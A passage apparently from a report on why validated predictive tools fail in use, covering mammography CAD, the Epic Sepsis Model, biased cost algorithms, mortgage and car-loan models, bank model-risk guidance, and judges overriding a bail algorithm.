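|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by 20%, but radiologists found hardly any more cancers. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The share of detected cancers that were in situ rose from 28% to 37%, perhaps because the software was good at marking specks of calcium, which often accompany these cancers. In-situ cancers are less dangerous than invasive ones, so finding more of them may save few lives.

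These results might have been poor because radiologists were still learning to use CAD and many were using it on film. Lehman and colleagues included only digital scans and found that CAD still made no difference, even when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using it.

The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have trusted the software too much. In an earlier test, radiologists were less likely to recall a woman with a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. However, the typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of scans, so the readings without it probably included only about 200 cancers. The researchers advise caution about this result.

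Neither comparison randomised patients. In the second, 83% of the scans read with CAD were of white women, compared with 49% of those read without it, and radiologists may have reserved CAD for difficult scans. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and time since the last mammogram, but could not adjust for everything that makes a scan hard to read. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from CAD, but weak evidence that it caused harm.

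A British trial had a more encouraging result. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported that one reader with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it detected 199. Apparently, CAD could largely replace a second reader. But most American mammograms had only one reader, so there was no second reader to replace.

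### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of the condition. The model scores each patient about every 15 minutes, based on data in the record such as vital signs, test results and medication. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals.

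Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the results were:

- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis (67%) and caught 843.
- About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (843 / 6,971).

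Staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they examined each patient only at the first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They would also already know about many of the cases. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

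Jercich reports Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a low threshold and had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the threshold is weak. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67% already missed. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC. The lack of local tuning is a better objection, because local data might have improved the ranking. The 183 patients matter too, but they would benefit only if staff still took alerts seriously after seeing so many false ones.

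TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that Epic also said customers could see the model's full formula. Seeing the formula can help a hospital check the model, but it is not a substitute for checking.

Some evidence suggests that the alerts helped patients. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent randomised trial in an emergency department, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. Even a model with mediocre accuracy may help if someone is ready to act on its alerts. However, an evaluation at another hospital found that patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

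### A target that included doctors' suspicions

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. A model trained this way learns to predict which patients doctors will recognise as having sepsis, and doctors miss some cases.

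In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. Using data from 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, giving it less information each time.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
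| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The scores it gave before doctors acted predicted sepsis no better than guessing.

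Accuracy fell partly because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. The highest figure in the table, 0.87, is therefore the least useful to a hospital that wants early warnings.

### New hospitals and a pandemic

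The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because very sick patients show many of the signs of sepsis without having it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

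Patel and colleagues pooled these results with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. But another Epic tool, which predicts patient deterioration, had a pooled AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. So a developer's figures can hold up elsewhere, but a hospital has to test each tool to find out whether they do.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. At the earlier rate per patient, there would have been about 620 alerts a day. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital paused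 the alerts.

The extra alerts clearly reflected a change in the mix of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. This change may not have made the model less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But the standard response to an alert assumed a bacterial infection, so even a correct warning might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19. A hospital can quickly detect that something has changed by counting alerts, but staff still have to look at outcomes to learn whether the tool is wrong.

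### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now tune the model on data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of the new model so far. It covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new model no longer seems to depend on doctors noticing sepsis first.

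The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts. Even at each system's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to work reliably in a patient's first hour. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour, before a blood count was available, which excluded 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

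The new model's alerts might also have made its results look better. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, a doubtful case could be counted as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model was introduced.

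In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version of a new sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model ran in silent mode, calculating scores that staff did not see. When the researchers used only the highest score from each stay before sepsis or discharge, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one. When they judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

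The first method can make a model look more accurate than it is, because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to repeated alerts. Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after the first one, so an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this muting, the AUC fell to 0.53.

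### Predicting cost instead of illness

A tool can also predict its target well and still choose the wrong patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more.

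The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the minimum score for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the software rated them as needing less help.

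Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the original problem, because a test on new patients would again have compared predicted costs with actual costs and found a good match.

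### Different failures need different checks

Distribution shift explains only some of these failures.

| Cause | Example | Distribution shift? | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital | Sepsis model's AUC from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals | Yes | Silent test on local patients |
| Changed patients | Surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Yes, though accuracy may not have fallen | Regular counts of alerts, then new outcomes |
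| Wrong target | Cost in place of health need; doctors' actions in place of sepsis | No | Comparison with the outcome that matters |
| Users' responses | Radiologists who dismissed CAD's marks or relied on them too much | No | Trial of decisions with and without the tool |

A tool can perform worse for more than one reason at once. The original sepsis model had a poor target, and its performance also varied between hospitals. The Leeds program was used on new patients and by less experienced doctors. These causes need different remedies. A developer can often correct for new patients by retraining the model on them, but retraining the cost model on newer bills would only have reproduced its bias. Silent mode is a safe way to test a model in a new hospital, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts or whether they will lose some of their own skill over the years.

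### What regulators ask for after approval

A company that wants to change an approved medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs another FDA review. This is awkward for AI tools, which developers may want to update often. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorise specific future changes in advance. The agency's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

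- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control those risks

For example, a mammography company might plan to retrain its software on scans from a new type of machine. It could commit to releasing the update only if its sensitivity on an unused test set is at most one percentage point below that of the version the FDA first authorised. Comparing every update with that first version would keep small losses from adding up.

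A change control plan covers changes the company makes to the software, so it offers less protection when the patients change and the software stays the same, as happened with sepsis alerts in 2020. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn about. But when software misses a cancer, people may not notice for years, and they may then mistake the error for an ordinary missed diagnosis. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA encouraged developers to plan how they would monitor AI devices in use, and that September it asked the public how best to measure the devices' performance.

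Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, especially for tools like the original Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released without FDA clearance. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. These figures may overstate how much hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital that had tested a model once could answer yes.

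Published evaluations are rarer still. Tuttle and colleagues knew of only three earlier outside validations of the revised sepsis model, although 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Some hospitals may run unpublished checks. But Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model that August, four years after the Michigan results and three years after Epic released a replacement.

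## Lending models when the economy and lenders changed

A mortgage lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, whereas a hospital can test a sepsis model within weeks because the outcomes appear during patients' stays. The lender keeps making new loans in the meantime, so if conditions change, a model that passed validation can make wrong predictions for several years of loans before anyone sees the outcomes. Economists have used the American subprime mortgage boom and the COVID-19 pandemic as natural experiments because both changed conditions for models that lenders and investors already trusted.

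### Lenders who stopped investigating

After 2000, US lenders sold investors many more of their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records). This practice, called securitisation, turns loans into tradable securities and moves the risk of default from the lender to the investors. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that securitisation also changed which borrowers got loans.

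Lenders report some facts about each loan to investors, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio). Investors can verify these facts, which economists call hard information. A loan officer may also learn that an applicant is about to lose their job, or that an appraiser exaggerated the value of the house. This soft information takes time to collect, and the lender cannot prove it to an investor.

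Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, and ten of them would default at a cost of $40,000 each. A loan officer can identify six of the ten by spending $500 on each applicant, or $50,000 in all. A lender that keeps its loans saves $240,000 by refusing those six, so the investigation is worth the money. A lender that sells 90% of its loans bears only a tenth of the losses, so refusing the six would save it $24,000. That is less than the investigation costs, so the lender stops investigating.

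Investors may suspect this and pay less for the loans. But a lower price does not restore the incentive to investigate, because a lender that did could not prove it and would get the same price as one that did not.

While the lender investigates applicants, it makes 94 loans and four default, or 4.3%. After it stops, it makes 100 loans and ten default. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 4.3%, and the higher risk doesn't show up in credit scores or loan-to-value ratios. The lender stopped screening because of its own incentives, whereas the parole board in the earlier example of 500 prisoners stopped because the tool made the decisions instead.

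This is a case of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships in past data can break down when people have reason to behave differently.

### Testing the explanation

Rajan and colleagues tested their account on subprime mortgages that lenders securitised between 1997 and 2006. According to their 2009 draft, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, so lenders were apparently paying less attention to everything else. Interest rates for people with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most.

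The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to loans from 2001 onwards. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation increased. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. They were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their job, income and assets, presumably because a loan officer had less left to discover about them.

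As a check, the researchers fitted a model to part of the earlier period and used it to predict defaults on later loans, from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged about zero. An investor who had tested a model this way would have had good reason to trust it just before it began to fail.

Falling house prices probably explain only part of the model's error. They can lead to default because a borrower who owes more than the house is worth cannot sell it to repay the loan, but the model already predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. The researchers also kept refitting the model to more recent loans and gave it the change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. About half of the error remained. State averages can hide steep local falls, so house prices may account for some of that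 half too.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes a similar test from 2012, in which An and colleagues fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003 and applied it to loans from 2006. The model underpredicted defaults by roughly 40%.

An error of that size is expensive for a lender that uses a fixed cutoff. In the earlier scorecard example, a good loan earned $300 and a default cost $6,000, so the lender broke even when about 4.8% of borrowers defaulted. If the model predicts a 4.8% default rate and that is 40% too low, the true rate is about 8% (4.8 / 0.6). The lender then loses about $200 per loan, on average, at the cutoff.

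Companies that rated mortgage securities corrected their models late. Rajan and colleagues note that Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after investors had started to lose money.

### Models that failed without private securitisation

Kiefer and Mayock, whose paper the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published, argue that securitisation cannot fully explain why default models failed. The models kept failing after private companies almost stopped securitising mortgages around 2008.

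Researchers used records of millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 to borrowers with both good and bad credit. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure within two years. They fitted a standard statistical model and a more sophisticated machine-learning method, called a random forest, to loans from one period and tested them on loans from another. Both quickly became less accurate outside the period they were fitted to.

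Kiefer and Mayock blame changes in what happens to borrowers after they get the loan. Suppose someone borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house and later loses their job. They can sell the house and repay the loan if it is now worth $220,000, but they may default if it is worth $170,000. A model fitted to loans from a rising market will underestimate the risk in a falling one, an example of concept shift. Kiefer and Mayock found support for this explanation in a long-running survey of American households.

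Their results show that stopping private securitisation would not have made default models reliable. But the results do not refute Rajan and colleagues, because a model can fail for more than one reason. Government-backed companies such as Freddie Mac also kept buying mortgages after 2008, so many lenders still passed on the risk of default.

A natural remedy is to fit the model to loans from good and bad years together. Kiefer and Mayock found that this generally made the standard model more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest. Even a model fitted to both kinds of years cannot predict whether a boom or a bust is coming.

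### How Loan Prospector changed the housing market

A widely used tool can change the conditions it operates in. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, study what happened when US lenders started using automated underwriting in the 1990s. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new rules based on statistics from past loans. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's rival system, mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines.

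Lenders probably chose between the two systems based on which company they already sold loans to, not on local house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could therefore separate the effect of the new rules from that of faster processing by comparing early users of the two systems.

Adopting Loan Prospector increased lending at high multiples of borrowers' income by an estimated 10%, compared with lenders in the same ZIP code that used Desktop Underwriter. This seems to be mainly because Loan Prospector put less weight on the share of income a borrower would spend on debt payments. In some reported cases it accepted borrowers whose debt payments would take up as much as 72% of their income. The increase in borrowing was spread across income levels. Faster processing mattered less, since automated underwriting shortened the average time from application to closing by only about four days.

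People who can borrow more can offer more for a house. A one standard deviation increase in the market share of early Loan Prospector lenders, an ordinary difference between areas, raised house prices by 1.8% over three years. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that the new rules may have contributed to the early stages of the national housing boom.

An earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded that the new technology did not materially affect house prices, partly because prices had not risen faster in lower-income areas. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that borrowing rose at every income level, so prices need not have risen faster in those areas, and that lenders adopted the technology gradually. They acknowledge that part of the price increase could have come from buyers who expected prices to keep rising.

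Computer scientists call it performative prediction when acting on predictions changes the outcomes being predicted. Illinois parole officers may have done this on a small scale when they watched high-risk parolees more closely. Loan Prospector could affect even people whose applications it never assessed, because they bought and sold houses in the same market.

Freddie Mac's evidence for Loan Prospector's accuracy came from loans a lender had made before the software was in use. When many lenders adopted it, people borrowed more and house prices rose. For a time, the higher prices probably made the software look better than it was, because borrowers in trouble could sell their homes instead of defaulting. Good results in those years could not show how the same loans would perform once prices fell.

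### Why shared rules make losses harder to spread

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices in two counties moved together more closely when their lenders relied on the same underwriting systems. A change to Freddie Mac's rules, for example, reached lenders across the country at once.

This makes it harder for a lender to protect itself by lending in many places. Suppose a lender has equal amounts of money in 50 counties, and losses vary by the same amount in each county. If the correlation between losses in any two counties is *ρ*, then

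variation in the lender's average loss = variation in one county × √((1 + 49*ρ*) / 50)

where variation means the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, the lender's average loss varies about 0.34 times as much as the loss in a single county. With a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 0.64, so the lender's results have become almost twice as variable.

A lending model could be right about the average risk of every loan even when many borrowers are likely to default at the same time. Validating its predictions for individual borrowers will therefore miss this danger, which also grows as more lenders use the same tool. In 2023, lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for about two-thirds of new US mortgages.

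### Car loans before and after COVID-19

The randomised trial in which software outperformed human underwriters on car loans ended in 2019, before the pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human decisions on car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

Many car lenders use software to approve or reject the clear cases and send the rest to human underwriters. A simple comparison of automated and human decisions would be misleading because the underwriters see harder applications. But at two lenders, the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores. It rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720 at Nissan, and by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700 at Volkswagen.

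Someone with a score of 721 is much like someone with 719, so if defaults jump at a cut-off between those scores, the likely reason is that software decided more of the applications above it. Khoei used about 180,000 loans to borrowers within 20 points of a cut-off and estimated how the difference between automated and human decisions changed when the pandemic began.

| Months after the loan | Extra defaults on automated loans before the pandemic | Increase in that difference after it began |
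|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| 24 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 36 | 1.6 | 14.3 |

The differences before the pandemic were not statistically significant. This fits the randomised trial, in which people and software did about equally well on low-risk loans. The increases at 24 and 36 months were significant at the 5% level, but the increase at 12 months was significant only at the 10% level.

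Khoei argues that human underwriters became more cautious while the software did not change. Compared with automated loans, the loans they approved became smaller and covered less of the car's value. Underwriters could have realised that government payments and pauses in debt collection had raised people's credit scores, or that some industries were about to lay off workers. Lenders could not retrain the software on the new conditions until enough borrowers had repaid or defaulted. This is plausible, but loan records do not show why underwriters made their decisions. The gap later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models.

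### Why the car-loan estimates are uncertain

Khoei's estimates seem too large to take literally. Only 2.7% of the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within 36 months, so the estimated increase of 14.3 percentage points is more than five times that rate. The data also fit a wide range of increases, from about 2 to 26 points. The results for loan terms are just as surprising, because they imply that automated loans grew by 57% of the car's value relative to human-approved ones, when the average loan covered 102% of it.

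The estimates are so large because the method divides the change in defaults at a cut-off by the change in automation there. After the pandemic began, passing a cut-off raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 5.6 percentage points. The estimate of 14.3 points therefore comes from a change in defaults of about 0.8 points (14.3 × 0.056), which the method multiplies by about 18. It would also multiply any change in defaults unrelated to automation at the cut-offs by the same amount.

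The pandemic may have been such a change. Before the pandemic, 4.8% of loans just below the cut-offs defaulted within 36 months, compared with 3.5% of loans just above them. The average for the whole period was 2.7%, so later loans must have defaulted much less often, perhaps because of government support.

If defaults fell by 60% on both sides of the cut-offs, the gap would shrink from 1.3 points to about 0.5, even with no change in how well the software and the underwriters judged borrowers. Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but in the same way before and after the pandemic began, so the adjustment may not remove this effect.

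Khoei also compared lenders that automated all their decisions with lenders that used both software and people, using about 4.5 million loans and allowing the effect of credit scores to change over time. This produced a more believable figure: default rates within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the others. Khoei compared types of borrower at 12 months and found that the rise was concentrated among people with below-median credit scores.

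But the two groups of lenders had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of the fully automated lenders' loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% of the other group's. Government support may have helped the other group's riskier borrowers more. That group also automated about three-quarters of its loans, so its human underwriters may not explain the difference.

Khoei's paper is therefore weak evidence that people outperform software in a crisis, and other researchers would need to find the same pattern at other lenders. Even if human underwriters are better in a crisis, a lender may not have enough of them. Khoei reports that lenders moved only a small share of decisions from software to people during the pandemic, and notes that training new underwriters takes time.

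### Online lenders in March 2020

Some lenders responded to the pandemic by, in effect, turning their models off. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studied a platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, demand for loans doubled from its pre-pandemic level, but the supply of credit collapsed. By the end of the month, most of the lenders had sharply reduced their lending or stopped.

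The researchers think the likely reason is that lenders no longer trusted their models because the economy had changed so much since the data was collected. According to the journal's summary, these lenders relied only on facts such as credit scores and bank statements, while traditional lenders also use what they have learned about a business over time. A bakery's bank statements from 2019 are little help in predicting whether it can repay a loan during a lockdown.

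An earlier version of the paper, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), argued instead that online lenders ran short of money because they depended on credit lines and on selling loans to investors, and the shock reduced the value of their existing loans. Both explanations could be true, since investors who doubt a lender's model are also less likely to fund its loans. But if funding was the main problem, a better model would not have kept the lenders in business that month.

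Halting lending was a sensible way to avoid bad loans, but it left small businesses without credit when they most needed it. A lender that delegates all its decisions to a model needs another way to make them, or it has to stop lending whenever it stops trusting the model.

### What US bank regulators expect

US bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on model risk, the potential harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. Three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to have independent experts challenge a model and, in most cases, to validate it before use. It suggests that a bank that urgently needs to use a model before validating it consider limiting the model's use or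 monitoring it more closely.

Validation under the guidance includes examining the model's assumptions and comparing its predictions with outcomes. Banks should also monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. Mortgage outcomes can take years to appear, so the other checks matter more for mortgage models. A reviewer in 2003 could have asked whether a default model assumed that lenders were still investigating borrowers. The reviewer could also have noticed, well before the defaults, that interest rates were following credit scores more and more closely.

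The guidance also tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. But a bank following this advice will look mainly at its own models, while Loan Prospector affected house prices because many lenders used it.

The guidance is not compulsory, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of the bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is addressed to banks, but Kiefer and Mayock report that other companies made half of US first mortgages by 2015. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

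The April guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because both are changing quickly. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use them, including in credit decisions. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent's failure increases, and that risk should be judged by how much authority a bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

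## Whether human reviewers correct a tool's errors

A human reviewer makes a tool's decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they add. The OCC's framework for AI in banks treats close human oversight as lowering a system's risk. Most partial delegation relies on the same idea, such as when a parole board may depart from a score or a doctor may ignore an alert.

### Two opposite errors

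Automation bias means giving a tool's output too much weight, so that a reviewer accepts it when it is wrong. The opposite error is an unwarranted override, which means rejecting a correct output. Trying to reduce one error can easily increase the other. If a hospital warns its doctors not to trust the software blindly, they will probably override it more often, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

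Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors but also overrides 45 of its 900 correct outputs. The total is now 105 errors, so the review has made things slightly worse. In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors can afford to override about 4.4% of correct outputs if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, but only 0.8% if it is wrong in 2%. As a tool improves, its reviewers have to become more selective to be of any use. (This counts all errors equally, such as missed cancers and unneeded tests.)

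Immigration detention offers a possible example of automation bias. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines what happened after a tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain people, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The officers may have taken the change as an instruction from above, so this is not clear evidence that they trusted the tool too much. Still, they could override the tool, and they did little to offset a large change in its recommendations.

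### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether experts who see a formula's answer can improve on it, which the early comparisons of experts and formulas could not show. It used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. The algorithm recommended jail for defendants with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 54% of the cases in which it recommended jail and 12% of those in which it recommended release.

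A judge might override the algorithm just because they want to release more people than it does, which reflects values, not skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest scores.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers also had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so they could plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. They extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, and repeated this for defendants below each score. Without this step, they could only have said that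 between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. The people in jail would then have had a misconduct rate of only

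(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%

so the judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point, and the data also fit a rate of around 20% for those in jail. The comparison with random choice is therefore much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The researchers got similar results for the second comparison when they changed the method of extrapolation, looked only at violent crime, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

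### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but nothing else in a judge's background made a detectable difference, including years of experience, political party and a law degree.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm for defendants who were similar on the facts it used, so the difference in the judges' performance probably came from how they used other information. Worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a report of a threat to a witness. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges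 gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

These comparisons are only suggestive. The researchers counted a judge as better unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the better group probably includes some judges whose overrides did harm.

The judges also had little chance to learn anything the report left out. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. A judge who questions defendants might find more good reasons to override the tool. Judges in the Dane County trial did better than the bail recommendations would have done alone, but that analysis also tested the recommendations' threshold, which this study excludes by design.

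In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, when the public was watching. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual decisions after the vote.

### Courts that changed less than forecast

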